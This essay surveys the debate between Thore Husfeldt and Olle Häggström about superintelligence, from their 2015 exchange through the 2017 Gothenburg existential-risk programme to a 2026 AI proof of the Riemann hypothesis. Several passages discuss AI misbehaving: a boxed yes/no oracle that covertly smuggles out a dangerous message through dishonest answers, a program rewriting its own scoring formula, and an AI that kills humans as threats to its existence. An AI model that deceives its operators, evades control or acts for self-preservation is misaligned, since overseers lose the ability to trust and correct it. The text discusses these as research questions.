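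Euronews, in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), reported that some people wonder whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence, but the proof does not show that superintelligence has arrived. Mathematics is only one kind of thinking, and it suits machines unusually well because a checker can verify whether they have succeeded. No comparable checker exists for judging whether a political compromise is wise, or whether a machine has understood what people want. Husfeldt's program only had to answer as Einstein would have, and Einstein would very probably have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did better, but the result doesn't show how well it would do at physics in 1905.

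A more worrying inference is that the same methods could improve AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, thinks they should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that this includes making better AI. If he is right, success in mathematics matters mainly as evidence that machines could soon take the step on which Bostrom's argument depends. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because only some parts of AI research have quick, clear tests, such as whether a program runs faster. Others need expensive experiments or a judgement about which question is worth asking.

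Still, it is the kind of evidence that sceptics used to ask for. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier many computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI started solving the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that even his most sceptical academic colleagues would have agreed. Husfeldt set no such test in his essay, so the proof does not show him to be inconsistent, but it does make his monster look much less remote.

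Häggström's reply has held up better, partly because he claimed less. He said in 2015 that he could not tell whether symbolic reasoning or machine learning was more promising, only that there seemed to be many ways forward. He did not foresee the timing either. He wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) that Alpöge's announcement had come as a huge surprise, and not only to commentators like Marcus. He also estimated a good chance of superintelligence "before the end of the century", which is still more than seventy years away.

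## What did they do in the 2017 Gothenburg programme, and what has each said since?

Two years after their exchange, Husfeldt and Häggström both took part in "Existential risk to humanity", a research programme that ran in Gothenburg from 1 September to 31 October 2017. The Gothenburg Chair Programme for Advanced Studies (GoCAS), a joint venture of Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, hosted it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was the scientific leader, and Häggström was the chief local organiser.

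The organisers wanted to consider all the threats together, which Häggström thought researchers seldom did. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, he argued that existential risks were greater than fifty years earlier, mainly as a side effect of new technology. The fields that worried him most (synthetic biology, AI and nanotechnology) were also among the most promising. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Existential risk to humanity* gives a practical reason for the broad view: if different disasters develop in similar ways, one precaution may help against several. For example, a plan for feeding people without farming would be useful after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The schedule included a full-day exercise in which officials, academics and companies would deal with a collapse of world agriculture.

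More than thirty researchers signed up, each for at least a week. Häggström (2019) recalled in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* that their daily seminars tended to go on for hours.

### Husfeldt at the workshop

The programme also held a public workshop on 7 and 8 September, with thirteen speakers and an expected audience of about eighty. Husfeldt's talk was titled "Plausibility and utility of apocalyptic AI scenarios" (Sandberg 2017). The organisers posted a video of it, but neither Sandberg nor Häggström described its content on his blog. It isn't clear from the title whether Husfeldt repeated his 2015 argument, revised it or talked about something else.

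He was a guest researcher in the programme as well as a speaker. In a post of 20 September, Häggström (2017) named him as one of four guest researchers interviewed for the Swedish Radio science programme *Vetandets värld*.

Some of the work discussed at the seminars appeared in March 2019 in a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. CSER, a Cambridge research centre for existential risk, lists the issue's ten papers, none of which Husfeldt wrote. Of the thirteen workshop speakers, only he and Katja Grace neither contributed a paper nor edited the issue. This is little evidence of his views, since he may have had nothing to submit.

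The issue did include other critics of Bostrom. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg examine the assumptions behind his argument. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools. People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains. If most human power comes from accumulated tools and knowledge, a more intelligent machine might not become powerful as quickly as Bostrom feared. But an AI with internet access would start with much of that knowledge.

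Seminar participants also questioned whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Sandberg reported discussions of "suffering risks", meaning futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. In a blog post that November, Häggström wrote that people who study existential risk easily assume, without thinking, that nothing could be worse than extinction. A humanity that colonised other galaxies and accidentally filled them with suffering might be worse.

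### Häggström's doubts about a theory he used

In his paper in the special issue, "Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations", Häggström questions the theory behind the paperclip story. The theory combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. It is named partly after Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher who wrote about an AI's likely intermediate goals before Bostrom did.

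The theory assumes that an AI has a definite ultimate goal, but it may not have one. Sandberg calls this problem "under-determination" and connects it with a talk by Stuart Armstrong on working out people's values from their behaviour. Someone who eats a doughnut every day may value pleasure over health, or may value health more but lack willpower, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Similarly, we could say that a chess program's goal is to win, or that its goal is to reach positions that get a high score from its built-in formula. Both descriptions predict the same moves during a game. But if the program became able to rewrite the formula, it would keep the formula accurate if its goal were to win, whereas it might make the formula give every position the maximum score if its goal were a high score. We can't use the theory to predict which will happen unless we know the program's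 actual goal, and there may be no fact about what that goal is.

An AI without a definite goal would not necessarily be safe, because people find it harder to guard against behaviour they can't predict. Still, Häggström was more sceptical of this part of Bostrom's argument than Husfeldt, who had accepted it in 2015.

He nevertheless thought the theory good enough to use in public. On 19 October he sat on a panel at the European Parliament in Brussels with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers fears of an AI apocalypse unfounded. Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström wrote that the question slightly annoyed him, because about twenty minutes earlier he had explained that, according to the theory, nobody would need to program this in. His use of the theory was consistent with his criticism of it, as long as he treated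 it as a guide to what is likely and not as a law.

Another of Häggström's papers from that year, which he described in the December post *Three papers on AI futurology*, deals with the control problem. It considers a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a superintelligent AI may only answer yes-or-no questions and its operators reset it after every answer. Each answer carries very little information, but twenty of them can spell out any one of about a million messages. Häggström asked whether the AI could smuggle out a dangerous message this way. He concluded that it might be able to in principle, but that it was unclear whether it could in practice. To do so, the AI would have to give some dishonest answers without the operators noticing.

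### What counts as evidence about the future?

Häggström also wrote two posts in 2017 about how people should argue when nobody knows whether superintelligence is near. Neither mentions Husfeldt, but both deal with the kind of uncertainty he and Häggström had disagreed about.

The first, from February, is about the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who misuses this asymmetry by putting the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike and taking the alternative for granted until the first is proved.

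He was criticising Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, two colleagues in Gothenburg who had attacked his book and Bostrom's at a seminar in May 2016. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. The question was whether human technology could achieve it by 2100, and Häggström thought neither answer should be the default. He complained that Lappin and Dubhashi dismissed all evidence for "yes" as showing a "mere logical possibility".

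To show what was wrong with this, Häggström imagined an opponent who makes the reverse mistake, insisting that superintelligence is within reach unless somebody proves that there is an obstacle. His example of an obstacle was a theorem showing that the only way to find a superintelligent AI is a brute-force search through a haystack the size of the Library of Babel. That is very close to Husfeldt's picture, although Häggström didn't endorse the imaginary opponent's demand for a proof. Husfeldt had no such theorem, but he had given reasons for his view and admitted that he might be wrong, so he does not fit the description of a vulgopopperian.

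A sceptic could object that most ambitious technologies fail, so "no" is the natural starting point. Häggström's exchange with Dubhashi on Facebook suggests a reply. Somebody had asked whether even a small probability of superintelligence would be worth considering, given the stakes. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he also ignored the probability that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses the risk altogether, but it has less force against someone who thinks the probability is low and is willing to explain why.

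The second post, from 27 October, is about the shorter term. The physicist Max Tegmark had written in his book *Life 3.0* that "virtually nobody" expected superhuman AI within the next few years. Häggström had been saying much the same, but in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0* (Häggström, 2017) he admitted that he had been quietly wondering what the evidence for this claim was.

He had just read an essay by Yudkowsky, who listed three reasons experts typically gave for thinking human-level AI was decades away. They did not know how to build it, they found even existing systems very hard to get working, and they saw every day how stupid those systems were. Yudkowsky argued that all three would probably still be true shortly before a breakthrough. If experts are just as likely to say these things two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, their saying so doesn't help anyone tell how far away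 it is.

Yudkowsky's argument may go a little too far, since at least a few experts would probably see how to build such a system as the date approached. It also gives no reason to think that a breakthrough is near. The next few years passed without superhuman AI, so the consensus was right, although the reasons for it may have been poor. Yudkowsky's argument counts against one part of Husfeldt's case, his observation that nobody knew how to follow a path to the monster, but it doesn't affect his argument that some searches are too large for any computer.

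Häggström wondered whether Tegmark had noticed the lack of evidence and chosen not to advertise it, perhaps to seem sober or to avoid causing panic. He added that one could perhaps argue that he should not have written his own post, for the same reasons. Publishing it anyway was consistent with his written objection in 2014 to people saying whatever seemed strategically useful.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind, an AI company, announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess in hours, starting with only the rules and using a great deal of computing power. It then played a hundred games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, winning 28 and drawing 72. Häggström wrote that this made him consider whether AI in general was advancing faster than he had thought, but acknowledged that his long attachment to chess might be making him overreact. In the same post he quoted Aaronson,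 who had written that the success of known methods on faster computers and larger datasets had surprised him, and that honesty required him to take the risk more seriously.

### Husfeldt on surveillance and teaching

Husfeldt was less impressed by progress of this kind. In April 2019 he told Arildsen that AI was still very specific. A chess computer, for example, solves one well-defined problem and cannot set itself a new one. He pointed out that in 1950 people thought that chess was a good measure of intelligence and that recognising faces was trivial, because one-year-olds can do it, but chess turned out to be much easier for a machine.

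Husfeldt called the paperclip example absurd but still said that, for the first time in history, a catastrophe like it could happen. In his version, people are the greatest threat to the computer's existence, so unless somebody has told it not to kill everyone, it does so before making any paperclips.

However, Husfeldt's main fear was that people whose values he did not share would use AI as a weapon. He thought that digital technology already allowed more surveillance than the East German state could ever have carried out, and he was troubled by how reasonable such surveillance can seem. If a man drinks three large beers in an hour and then gets into his car, his credit card, his phone and the car's locking system leave digital traces that somebody could, in principle, use to stop him before he drives off. It is hard to argue that his privacy matters more than the schoolchildren he might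 run over. But Husfeldt said that if someone watches everything we do, we have in a way become robots ourselves.

In November 2017 Häggström wrote that in his talks about the future of AI, he usually called autonomous weapons the most urgent problem. So he and Husfeldt both thought the most pressing danger was what people might do with AI that was far from superintelligent, though Häggström gave more weight to what might come later.

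After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Husfeldt turned to its effects on universities. He and his colleague Stefan Heinrich presented their thoughts at a department meeting on 17 January, according to ITU's *ChatGPT here I come* (2023). That spring he discussed the subject with the philosopher John Danaher on a podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions' *GPT* (2023). He described four models of what a university education is for, paying particular attention to "signalling", the theory that a degree is valuable largely because it shows employers that the graduate is able and hard-working. A good essay is much weaker evidence of ability if a machine could have written it.

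Husfeldt has made no known statement about existential risk since 2019, so it is unclear whether progress in machine learning has changed his view of it.

### Häggström on the AI race

Häggström has become much more worried. In 2014 he could not say whether 2030 or 2200 was the better guess for a breakthrough. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023), an afterword to a new edition of his Swedish book on thinking machines, he wrote that he expected AI to transform society within a decade or two, and perhaps sooner. In the first edition, two years earlier, he had described AI development as hotter than ever. He thought developments since then amounted to a technological leap, with consequences that could be almost limitlessly good or could include human extinction.

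Since then Häggström has increasingly criticised the companies that build AI. In August 2025 he accused the leading ones of proceeding at "reckless speed" without asking people's permission to risk their lives, which he called a moral trespass against humanity. This argument differs from the ones he had with Husfeldt because it concerns who has the right to take a risk. It applies even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the risk is large enough that the people exposed to it should have a say.

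Häggström also objects when people describe him as predicting doom. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he writes that he sees a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse within the coming decade or so, but does not claim that it will happen. He says that more than one professor of science or engineering has had great difficulty with this distinction. In the title of another talk, he warned that the fog is thick, the precipice may be near and we are ill-prepared. He called the title deliberately melodramatic, but explains in *The fog is thick* that he did not mean it ironically.

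In 2015 Husfeldt thought that one technical obstacle, the size of the search, would probably keep the monster out of reach. Häggström now treats a severe technical obstacle on the way to more powerful AI as only one of roughly three broad ways humanity might avoid the catastrophe.
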